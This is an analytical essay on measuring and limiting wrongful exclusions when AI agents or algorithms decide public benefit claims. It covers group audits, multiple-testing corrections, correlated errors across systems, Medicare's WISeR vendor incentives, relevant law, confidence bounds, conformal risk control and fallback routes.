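Errors can also fall on the same people month after month. Suppose a payment check wrongly stops payments to 2% of entitled people each month. If the errors are random, the chance of receiving every payment in a year is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or 78.5%, so 21.5% of people miss at least one. Only about 110 of the 70,000 miss three or more. If the check always stops the same 2%, then 1,400 people receive nothing all year and nobody else misses a payment. The monthly error rate is 2% in both cases. To tell them apart, the agency can count how many of the people wrongly stopped in January were wrongly stopped again in February. The share will be about 2% if errors are random and 100% if they always fall on the same people.

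### Choosing groups and comparing them

Agencies usually start with legally protected traits, such as sex, ethnicity, age and disability. They should also define groups by how the system can fail, because those groups may show larger gaps and make it clearer what to fix. In Jharkhand, for example, most of the harm from the fingerprint check fell on households without a linked identity number.

| How the agent can fail | Group to compare | Where to find its members |
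|---|---|---|
| The scanner cannot read a worn fingertip | Manual workers and older people | Occupation and birth date |
| The agent projects income from one payslip | People whose pay varies from week to week | Wage records |
| The agency sends codes and notices by text | People without a phone of their own | Missing or shared numbers |
| The agent misreads an answer in another language | People who asked for an interpreter | Call and application records |
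| The agent merges two households into one | People in shared housing | Addresses with several claims |

Small groups need extra sampling and then weighting, as do the rarer types of denial in an audit. If 1,400 of the agency's entitled people speak mainly Vietnamese, a random sample of 2,000 entitled people will include only about 40 of them. An exclusion rate of 10% among those 40 would have a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Sampling 400 Vietnamese speakers reduces the margin to 3 points.

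The comparison should cover entitled people only, because approval rates can be equal when one group is wrongly excluded more often, and can differ when nobody is. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, 800 of them entitled in the first and 600 in the second. The agency approves 600 people in each district, all of them entitled. The approval rates are equal, but the agency has excluded a quarter of the entitled people in the first district and none in the second. If it had made no mistakes, the approval rates would have been 80% and 60%.

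Comparing many groups produces false alarms. If an agency tests 40 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one gap that is due to luck, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a group is flagged only if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, is below 0.125%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.125%, the second with 0.25%, the third with 0.375% and so on, then flags every group up to the last one that falls within its limit. If the three smallest p-values are 0.05%, 0.18% and 0.31%, and the rest are above 5%, Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. Benjamini–Hochberg allows some false alarms but keeps their expected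 share of the flagged groups to 5%, which seems better when the next step is only to investigate further.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction can change the result a great deal. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of job positions for lower selection rates among Black applicants and found a substantial and statistically significant gap in 17.6% of positions before the correction and 10.6% afterwards. In a large agency, even very small gaps can be statistically significant. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether each group's gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, such as two percentage points, and apply the same correction.

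### Groups that nobody has named or recorded

Some of the worst-affected groups will be ones nobody thought to check. An agency can use software to search for them, but a search that tries enough combinations will always find some gaps by chance. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday scenarios in which language models playing people of different races, genders or politics made different choices. When a scenario showed no significant gap, the researchers could have a model write another, up to three more times. They say that the 506 cases are not an estimate of how common bias is. Four independent tests at the 5% level will find a gap 19% of the time even where none exists. An agency should therefore search one half of its cases and test whatever it finds on the other half.

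A Dutch case shows what such a search can do when an agency has no record of ethnicity. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a simple rule to score more than 350,000 people on the risk that they were receiving grants improperly. The rule gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but DUO disproportionately checked students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

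Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, searched for the affected students without using ethnicity. The outcome they examined was whether a student was rated high-risk. Their software starts with all students in one cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which this outcome varies most into two, grouping students with similar characteristics. They then use a separate part of the data to test whether the gap for the worst cluster is real, with a Bonferroni correction. The worst cluster contained more vocational students, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15–18 or 25–50.

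This result is weaker than it sounds, because education, age and distance from parents were the rule's own inputs, so the software largely rediscovered the rule. The link to migration background came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which held data on where students and their families came from and supplied totals for groups of students. Where such an office exists, this is probably the best method, since the agency never sees anyone's ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues note that European privacy law restricts collecting such data, and that the EU's AI Act may allow an exception for detecting bias.

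Where no office can match the records, the agency can ask a random sample of claimants about their background, through a separate body and with a promise that the answers won't affect their claims. Some will decline. In the hiring data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Guessing ethnicity from surnames or neighbourhoods covers everyone but tends to understate gaps between groups. Suppose the true exclusion rates in two groups of equal size are 10% and 20%, and the guess is wrong for a fifth of each group. The measured rates will be 12% and 18%, so a 10-point gap will look like a 6-point gap.

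### Barcelona's employment agency

Equal totals can conceal unequal treatment at earlier steps. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The service assigns it to an analyst.
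3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gaps appeared at the matching and shortlisting stages. Analysts and the platform matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and the pay gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Shortlisting rates also differed:

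| Type of job or candidate | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the dataset contained none. The service may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

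Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall outcomes would have passed the system. That comparison is a little unfair, because the equal totals are for hiring while most of the gaps are in shortlisting, and the service did not systematically record what happened after a shortlist went to the employer. The data also leave out qualifications and work experience, so they show who got less far, but not whether those people were as qualified as the people who got further. They also can't show whether the platform or the analysts caused the gaps, because TalentClue's matching method is secret and nobody recorded the analysts' keywords or the profiles that a search left out. An agency buying an AI agent can avoid such missing records by requiring the agent to log every search, including the people it did not return.

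The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting rates for both sexes fell by about half. That fall alone would have halved the gap to a little over 3 points, so it explains only part of the narrowing.

### Why a fixed threshold misleads

The Barcelona audit treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This is the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to screen for discrimination in hiring. It works badly for benefits, where agencies approve most entitled people. If an agency approves 99% of entitled people in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.81 and the agency passes. But it wrongly excludes 20% of entitled people in the second group, twenty times the 1% it excludes in the first.

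A threshold can also fail because groups live in different places. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated cities of 800 people where they knew whether the decisions were fair. They paired people with similar merits and looked for pairs in which the person from the area with more members of a protected group got the worse outcome. Some such pairs occur by chance even under a fair system, and their number depends on where people live and on whether outcomes cluster for innocent reasons, such as a local labour market.

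The researchers set a threshold that 5% of fair cities without clustering would exceed. When they applied it to fair cities with innocent clustering, it wrongly flagged 21.0% if the auditor knew exactly where the protected group lived and 9.2% if the auditor had to estimate this. Larger samples reduced these false alarms only slightly. Comparing each city with simulated fair outcomes for its own population lowered the rates to 6.2% and 3.4%, respectively.

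| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |

The borrowed threshold misclassifies both the fair city and the unfair one, while the cities' own thresholds classify both correctly. The researchers chose these two cities to illustrate the point. The better method still has a serious weakness. With estimated locations, it detected only 22.4% of unfair cities, compared with 27.4% for the borrowed threshold, so passing the test is weak evidence that a city is fair. Somebody must also decide beforehand how much regional variation to treat as fair. A benefits agency could use the same idea more simply, by comparing claimants within each district as well as across the whole country.

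### The same person refused everywhere

A wrong birth date in a shared database can cost the cleaner her food aid, her health cover and her unemployment pay. Three separate audits would count three errors and might never reveal that they happened to one person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, offer a measure for this:

Concentration ratio = share of people failed by every system ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

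Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to three benefits, and each programme wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the errors were independent, all three programmes would wrongly refuse 0.1% of these people (10% × 10% × 10%), or 10 people. If the agencies link their audits and find 200, the ratio of actual to expected cases is 20. They should publish the 200 as well, since a high ratio can describe very few people. A high ratio also doesn't prove that shared software caused the errors, because a person without a phone may struggle with three unrelated systems.

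The largest test on real decisions comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored using online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for rejection every time. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would produce about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, about 21 (4%) were recommended for rejection every time, compared with almost none if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, rejections did match what independence would predict, but the experimenters had designed those applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some of the pymetrics applicants may have suited none of the jobs. The researchers had no measure of their quality.

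Buying models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, though mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when language models graded work, they repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge.

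None of these studies measured wrongful refusals of public benefits. The closest is the 2022 paper, which trained models on US census data to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. When models were trained on the same people's data, they generally failed the same individuals more often, and the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups. In tests on images and text, sharing a large pre-trained model did not reliably have this effect. Shared training data could plausibly have the same effect in benefits decisions, but the size of that effect is unknown.

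Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the claim that sharing an algorithm excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. This applies to a programme like Novissi, which had a fixed number of places. They accept that the argument fails where everyone above a set score succeeds. Most entitlements resemble that case, so a second, different check could help an entitled person without taking anything from someone else. They also point out that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and fix. The same is true of a shared database, where correcting the cleaner's birth date once could restore all three benefits.

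### Should error rates be equal?

The agency could close the gap between 41% and 1% by excluding 41% of everyone. That would meet a target based only on equality, but it would leave 28,700 people without help instead of 2,100. No agency would propose this, but one might do something milder, such as withdrawing a phone app that lets most people renew in five minutes, and sending everyone back to the queue, because some claimants have no phone.

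The case for equal rates is stronger when money for repairs is short. Suppose the agency can afford either interpreters, who would prevent 500 of the 1,435 wrongful exclusions in the small group, or a better payslip reader, which would prevent 600 of the 665 in the rest. The payslip reader would help more people. But an agency that always chooses this way may never help the small group, whose members would still face a 41% risk of wrongful exclusion. If the same members also lose their benefit month after month, or in several programmes at once, a count of people understates what they lose. The interpreters then look like the better choice, even though they help 100 fewer people. Either way, the agency should close gaps by lowering the highest rate, and check that doing so has not raised any other group's rate.

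Equality also depends on which rate the agency compares, as the Amsterdam figures showed for fraud flags. For denials, let q be the fraction of a group's applicants who are entitled, e its exclusion rate, and d the fraction of ineligible applicants whom the agency correctly refuses. Then:

Wrongful-denial share = q × e ÷ (q × e + (1 − q) × d)

If two groups have the same e and d but a different q, their wrongful-denial shares must differ, unless the agency makes no wrongful denials or no correct ones. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the agency refuses 10% of the entitled and 90% of the ineligible in both:

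| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled applicants | 800 | 500 |
| Entitled people refused | 80 | 50 |
| Ineligible people refused | 180 | 450 |
| Exclusion rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful-denial share | 31% | 10% |

The agency could equalise the last row without changing how it treats ineligible people. It could cut wrongful refusals in group A from 80 to 20, lowering that group's exclusion rate to 2.5%, or raise wrongful refusals in group B from 50 to 200, raising that group's rate to 40%. Either change would give entitled people in the two groups unequal chances of being refused, so the exclusion rate is the better measure to compare.

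## Setting a limit on wrongful exclusion and proving it is met

An agency that has measured its exclusion rate still has to decide what rate it will accept. American food aid already has a limit, but for payment errors. States with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases from October 2027. USDA put the national rate at 10.62% in fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments.

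Wrongful denials don't raise this rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that auditors sample households that receive benefits, add up the money overpaid and underpaid, and divide by the total paid. A state can even lower its rate by refusing people whose income is hard to work out. Suppose the invented agency pays 65,000 households the same amount each, and 7% of the money is in error. Among the 5,000 households with irregular earnings, 20% of the money is in error. If the agency refused all 5,000, its error rate would fall to 5.9% and it would avoid the charge, even if all of them were entitled to help.

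States with error rates of 6% or more must also send USDA a plan for correcting their errors, and some may owe a separate fine. USDA lists no penalty for wrongful denials, and the cost-sharing formula does not use the Case and Procedural Error Rate, which covers denials. Cost sharing may start later than planned, because a Senate committee has approved a farm bill that would delay it. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme.

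### A simulation of AI-assisted review

Agencies can reduce payment errors by having experienced staff check cases before the first payment. Staff can't check every case, so Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of directing their checks, using federal audit records from 2024. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest ones for mistakes. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income a caseworker entered. The third combines the two. Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

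Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below the limit, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the AI would perform and did not have a language model read any files. The assumptions were that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. Checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case without a flag would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. Much of the cost advantage follows from these assumptions, although the combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them. Results for AI flags alone were less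 stable, with between 14 and 27 jurisdictions brought below the limit depending on which errors the AI could detect.

The audit records contain no refused households, so the simulation can't show whether these reviews would prevent wrongful denials. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this and warns that mistaken flags could slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents. If the cleaner misses such a request and loses her claim, the state's payment error rate will not rise. The reviews could also help her, since some of the errors they correct are underpayments. A state could get more use from the same software by running it on refusals before it sends the letters, for example to check whether a "missing" payslip is already in the file.

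### Paying vendors for refusals

Medicare's WISeR pilot gives private companies a direct financial interest in refusals. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to seek approval in advance for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. A technology company in each state uses AI to help review the requests. About 207,500 people in the six states used one of these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

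When the company refuses a request and the refusal stands, it earns a share of what Medicare saves. To calculate the payment, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, starts from the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for quality (*WISeR Model Payment Methodology*).

Officials say that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous", as Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. CMS argues that its payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, but the company gets only one payment per patient for each service, so processing resubmissions after a careless refusal can cost it money. It also loses its payment if an appeal succeeds. A clinician must review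 every refusal, and CMS audits decisions and can withhold payments or end a contract.

These safeguards work best when somebody challenges the refusal. Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands and correctly refuses 1,000 requests, which brings in $100,000. If it also wrongly refuses 500 and doctors get 100 of those overturned, it is paid for 1,400 refusals and receives $126,000 even after a 10% cut. Leaving aside the cost of handling resubmissions, the company would lose money on the wrongful refusals only if doctors got about 390 or more of the 500 overturned, or if CMS used its stronger penalties.

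The early approval figures are hard to interpret. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that the company in Texas initially approved about 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first check. This supports CMS's claim that human review matters, but it also means that failing the first check was a poor guide to whether Medicare should pay. Private Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a lower approval rate is not in itself evidence of wrongful refusals. EFF found that the company in Washington state refused more requests than it approved in its first three months, but that does not show whether the refusals were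 wrongful or justified.

Delays are better documented. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Ohio's company told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was, but doctors there still complained of waits lasting weeks. Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed. In a June 2026 letter published by DelBene's office (2026), lawmakers asked CMS for the number of approvals, refusals and appeals in each state.

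CMS could remove the incentive by paying the companies for each review regardless of outcome, much as it pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews. If it keeps the present system, it could charge companies for wrongful refusals found in random audits. The charge would have to be large because the audits would miss most wrongful refusals. If auditors checked one refusal in 20, a company that gained $100 from each wrongful refusal would break even at a charge of $2,000 for each one found.

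### What the law requires

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away benefits without due process. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts decide how much protection a claimant needs by weighing what the claimant stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't weigh the risk of a mistake without measuring its error rate, so using AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. They make a similar argument from the law that forbids "arbitrary" agency decisions.

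No court has yet made this a general duty to evaluate. A federal appeals court granted immunity to the officials who supervised Michigan's MiDAS because earlier cases had not clearly established that what happened to the remaining plaintiffs was unlawful. In Missouri, the judge ordered monitoring of the state's call waits and interviews. That is closer to what Ho and colleagues want, but the case was about telephone queues, not AI.

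Federal agencies have more specific duties under a 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. It presumes AI to be "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for deciding claims for federal benefits, checking continued eligibility or detecting fraud, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment, and monitor the system once it is in use. People must have access to a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. The presumption also covers the allocation of care in public insurance, so WISeR may well fall under these rules.

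Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements. But small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Such software could refuse thousands of people because of a wrongly coded income limit, and none of these requirements would apply.

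The larger gap is that the memorandum binds federal agencies, while states decide most claims for food aid, Medicaid and unemployment benefits. In guidance for states, USDA (2024) treated a tool that recommends a decision to a caseworker as seriously as one that decides. But that guidance consists of recommendations, and USDA based it on the OMB memorandum that the 2025 one replaced.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must manage the system's risks and state how accurate it is, and public bodies must assess its effects on people's rights before they first use it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

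None of these laws sets a maximum rate of wrongful exclusion. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and OMB leaves the standard to each agency. A single limit would not suit every programme, since a wrongly refused bus pass does less harm than a wrongly refused operation. But the 6% limit on payment errors shows that a legislature can set a numerical limit.

### Choosing the limit

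A limit depends on how much worse it is to refuse an entitled person than to pay someone who isn't entitled. Suppose the invented agency can run an agent at four settings, from strict to lenient. The last two columns add up the harm, counting each person paid in error as 1 and each entitled person refused as either 1 or 3:

| Setting | Entitled people refused | Ineligible people paid | Harm if a refusal counts 1 | Harm if a refusal counts 3 |
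|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 23,000 |
| Moderate | 3,500 | 4,000 | 7,500 | 14,500 |
| Lenient | 2,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Very lenient | 1,400 | 10,000 | 11,400 | 14,200 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the moderate setting is best, and the agency should accept an exclusion rate of about 5%. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the lenient setting is best, with a rate of about 3%. The same reasoning applies to a single doubtful claim. If a wrongful refusal is k times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should refuse only when the probability that the person is entitled is below:

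1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k at 3, that is 25%. With k at 9, it is 10%.

The case for a high k is that the agency can often recover an overpayment, while back pay can't undo an eviction or a missed course of treatment. The case for a lower k is that wrongful payments use up money meant for others and may reduce public support for the programme. Officials should choose k openly, because the rules they set already imply a value for it. Requiring the second payslip considered earlier would have stopped 800 wrongful payments and excluded 1,500 entitled people, so an agency that requires it is treating a wrongful refusal as only about half as bad as a wrongful payment. For people in the programme, the federal payment error rate counts a dollar of underpayment the same as a dollar of overpayment, but it gives no weight to people wrongly refused.

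The agency should also compare the agent with its caseworkers. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of entitled people and the agent wrongly refuses 4%, rejecting the agent for missing a 3% limit would leave more people without help. Ho and colleagues worry that agencies must test new AI when they have never measured how often the staff it would replace make mistakes. But if the agent only had to beat the caseworkers, an agency whose caseworkers wrongly refuse many people could adopt an agent that wrongly refuses almost as many. It seems best to require the agent to do better than caseworkers before launch, and to set a date by which it must also meet the limit.

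Showing that the agent does better than caseworkers takes more cases than an agency might expect. In the earlier test on 200 entitled people, caseworkers wrongly refused ten whom the agent approved, and the agent wrongly refused four whom the caseworkers approved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. With 800 people and a split of 40 to 16, the figure would be about 0.2%.

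If caseworkers will use the agent's advice, the agency has to test the caseworkers and the agent together. In 1989 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tried software that guided telephone staff through the questions to ask taxpayers. Accuracy seemed to improve by 21%, but GAO found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS had done more testing.

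An overall limit of 3% could still permit the 41% exclusion rate described earlier for a small group, so each group needs its own limit, perhaps 5%. Severe harm needs a stricter limit, such as allowing no more than 0.5% of entitled people to go without the benefit for over three months. For a programme that pays for dialysis, even a week without coverage could count as severe.

### Proving that the limit is met

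Suppose auditors investigate 300 randomly chosen denials and find none of them wrong. Some of the agency's other denials could still be wrong, because a sample can miss rare mistakes. If 1% of all denials were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its denials are wrong. This figure is the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that remains plausible given the sample.

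When auditors do find mistakes, the agency looks for the error rate at which a result that good or better would occur only 5% of the time:

| Denials audited | Found wrong | Share found wrong | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

To prove that the share is below 2%, the agency should compare the limit with the last column. The audit of 500 fails this test and the audit of 1,000 passes, although both found 1% wrong.

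A good agent can also fail a small audit. If only 0.5% of an agent's denials are wrong, it has just a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without a mistake, so the audit will usually fail to prove that its error rate is below 1%. With 2,000 audits, the agency can allow up to 12 mistakes and still prove the same limit, and this agent will pass about 79% of the time. The agency should set the sample size and the pass mark before it starts, because auditing until the result looks good makes an agent more likely to pass by luck.

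Each limit needs its own sample. To show that fewer than 0.5% of entitled people suffer severe harm, the agency must sample about 600 of them and find no such case. If it tests ten groups and wants 95% confidence in all ten results together, it can use a 99.5% bound for each. Finding no cases among 300 people in a group then shows only that the group's share is below about 1.8%.

Even a few unresolved cases weaken the proof substantially. If auditors find no mistakes among 294 denials but can't decide the other six, the cautious approach is to count all six as wrong. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from 1% to about 3.9%.

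These bounds apply to the share of denials that are wrong, so the agency still has to convert them into an exclusion rate. In the audit of 1,200 denials, the interval for the wrongful-denial share ended at 22.6%. That is 7,910 of the 35,000 denials. If the agency correctly approved 63,000 entitled people, then:

Upper exclusion rate = 7,910 ÷ (7,910 + 63,000) = 11.2%

The interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so this is a 97.5% bound, slightly more cautious than the others. The 63,000 is also an estimate, so if an audit of payments could rule out only figures below 62,000, the agency should use 62,000, which gives 11.3%.

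The agency can work backwards in the same way to plan an audit. A limit of 3% for about 70,000 entitled applicants allows about 2,100 wrongful refusals. If a new agent refuses 30,000 people, no more than 7% of those refusals can be wrong if the agency is to meet the limit. An audit of 600 refusals that found 30 wrong, or 5%, would have an upper bound of about 6.7% and would just pass.

Even then, the agency has proved nothing about people who never received a formal denial, such as the 10,000 entitled people who abandoned the form. A limit that leaves them out would reward an agent for asking so many questions that people give up.

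### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

An audit shows whether an agent has met a limit, while conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a setting that should meet it. Suppose the agent scores each claim by how likely the person is to be entitled. It automatically refuses a claim that scores below a threshold, and otherwise approves it or passes it to a caseworker. Lowering the threshold reduces wrongful refusals but gives caseworkers more work.

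The agency collects a random sample of people whom investigators have found to be entitled, and scores their claims. It then chooses the highest threshold for which:

(Sampled people refused + 1) ÷ (sampled people + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 people and a limit of 1%, the agent can refuse at most nine of them, because (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) is exactly 1%. The agency can therefore set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next entitled applicant is drawn from the same population, her score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000. The agent refuses her only if her score is among the ten lowest, which has a 1% chance. This holds however inaccurate the scores are, but with poor scores the threshold will be so low that the agent refuses hardly anyone by itself.

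The method can also limit the severity of harm. For example, the agency could record how many weeks each person would go without the benefit, up to 30. It would then use the total number of those weeks instead of the number of people refused, and add 30 instead of 1 in the numerator. This works as long as lowering the threshold never increases anyone's loss.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the agency might have drawn. With a different 999 people, the threshold would be a little higher or lower, and in about 46% of samples the true rate of wrongful refusal would be above 1%. An agency that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the limit should allow only four refusals among the 999. The guarantee also covers only automatic refusals, not caseworkers' decisions on the claims they receive.

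The proof no longer holds if the mix of applicants changes. Suppose people with irregular pay make up 5% of entitled applicants in the sample, and the agent's threshold leads it to wrongly refuse 8% of them and about 0.6% of everyone else, or about 1% overall. If a large employer then switches to casual contracts and the group grows to 40% of entitled applicants, the overall rate rises to about 3.6%. The agency can correct for this by giving the group more weight when it sets the threshold, but only if it notices the change and the scores still work as well within each group as they did before.

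Selective labels invalidate the guarantee if the agency takes its whole sample from the 63,000 entitled people it correctly paid, as it may do because they are easy to find in its records. Suppose the resulting threshold refuses 1% of them, or 630 people. The 7,000 entitled people whom caseworkers wrongly refused probably have more confusing files, and the same threshold might refuse 20% of them, or 1,400. The true rate would then be 2,030 ÷ 70,000, or 2.9%, almost three times the limit. To avoid this, the agency needs to include entitled people found in its denial audit and weight them to make up a tenth of the sample, because wrongly refused people are a tenth of all entitled applicants.

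## Designing a fallback for people the system fails

An agent that just meets a 3% limit on wrongful exclusions still leaves 2,100 of the invented agency's 70,000 entitled applicants without help. Some of them could get the benefit through a fallback, such as a phone line, a second proof of identity or an official with the power to overrule the software. A fallback only helps people who know about it, and the best time to tell them is when the main route fails. If the face check rejects the cleaner, the agent should give her a number to call even if she doesn't ask.

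The fallback also has to work without whatever has failed. In Jharkhand, the fallback for a failed scan was a code sent by text message. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reports that few recipients had a phone number that was reliably available and correctly linked to their Aadhaar record. The code was probably useless to people without a linked Aadhaar number, who lost the most.

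How quickly a fallback must work depends on the benefit. In Rajasthan, 70% of the people who went without rations because of failed scans had to come back the next day. A labourer who has to return for a monthly ration may lose some wages, but a dialysis patient may not be able to wait a day.

Nobody who gains from a refusal should control the fallback. Kotwal and Ramaswami point out in *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* (2018) that a ration dealer can falsely tell a customer that her scan failed. An override doesn't help her if she has to ask the same dealer for it. A contractor that earns a share of the money saved by refusals has a similar conflict of interest.

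### Andhra Pradesh's smartcards

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced fingerprint checks for two cash programmes while still allowing people to be paid in other ways. One programme guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year, and the other pays pensions to poor people who are elderly, widowed or disabled. Claimants gave ten fingerprints and a photograph, and received a smartcard linked to a new bank account. They could then collect their money from a bank's agent in the village. Before this, workers often handed their identity papers to local officials, who collected their wages and sometimes kept part of the money.

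*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) evaluated the cards in an experiment covering 157 sub-districts and 19 million people. A lottery decided which sub-districts got the cards first and which got them two years later. The economists then matched household surveys to official payment records, as they later did in Jharkhand.

In the work programme, the wait between working and collecting pay fell by 29%. Leakage, meaning government money that never reached workers, fell by 41%, or 12.7 percentage points. J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*, a summary by a research network, reports that pension leakage fell by 47%. The share of households that reported taking part in the work programme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%, and access to pensions did not change. The researchers found no sign of harm to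 the poorest households.

They think one reason was that the card was not compulsory. After two years, only about half of payments went through the new system, and people without a card could still collect their money. When the technology failed, staff could take fingerprints on paper or have a trusted local official vouch for the person. Keeping the old route open protected people who could not enrol, but leakage did not fall for workers without cards, who remained exposed to the same theft as before.

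Faster payment probably had little to do with fingerprints, since workers with and without cards both got their money sooner. J-PAL credits the banks and their village agents, whom the state paid a 2% commission on every payment they delivered.

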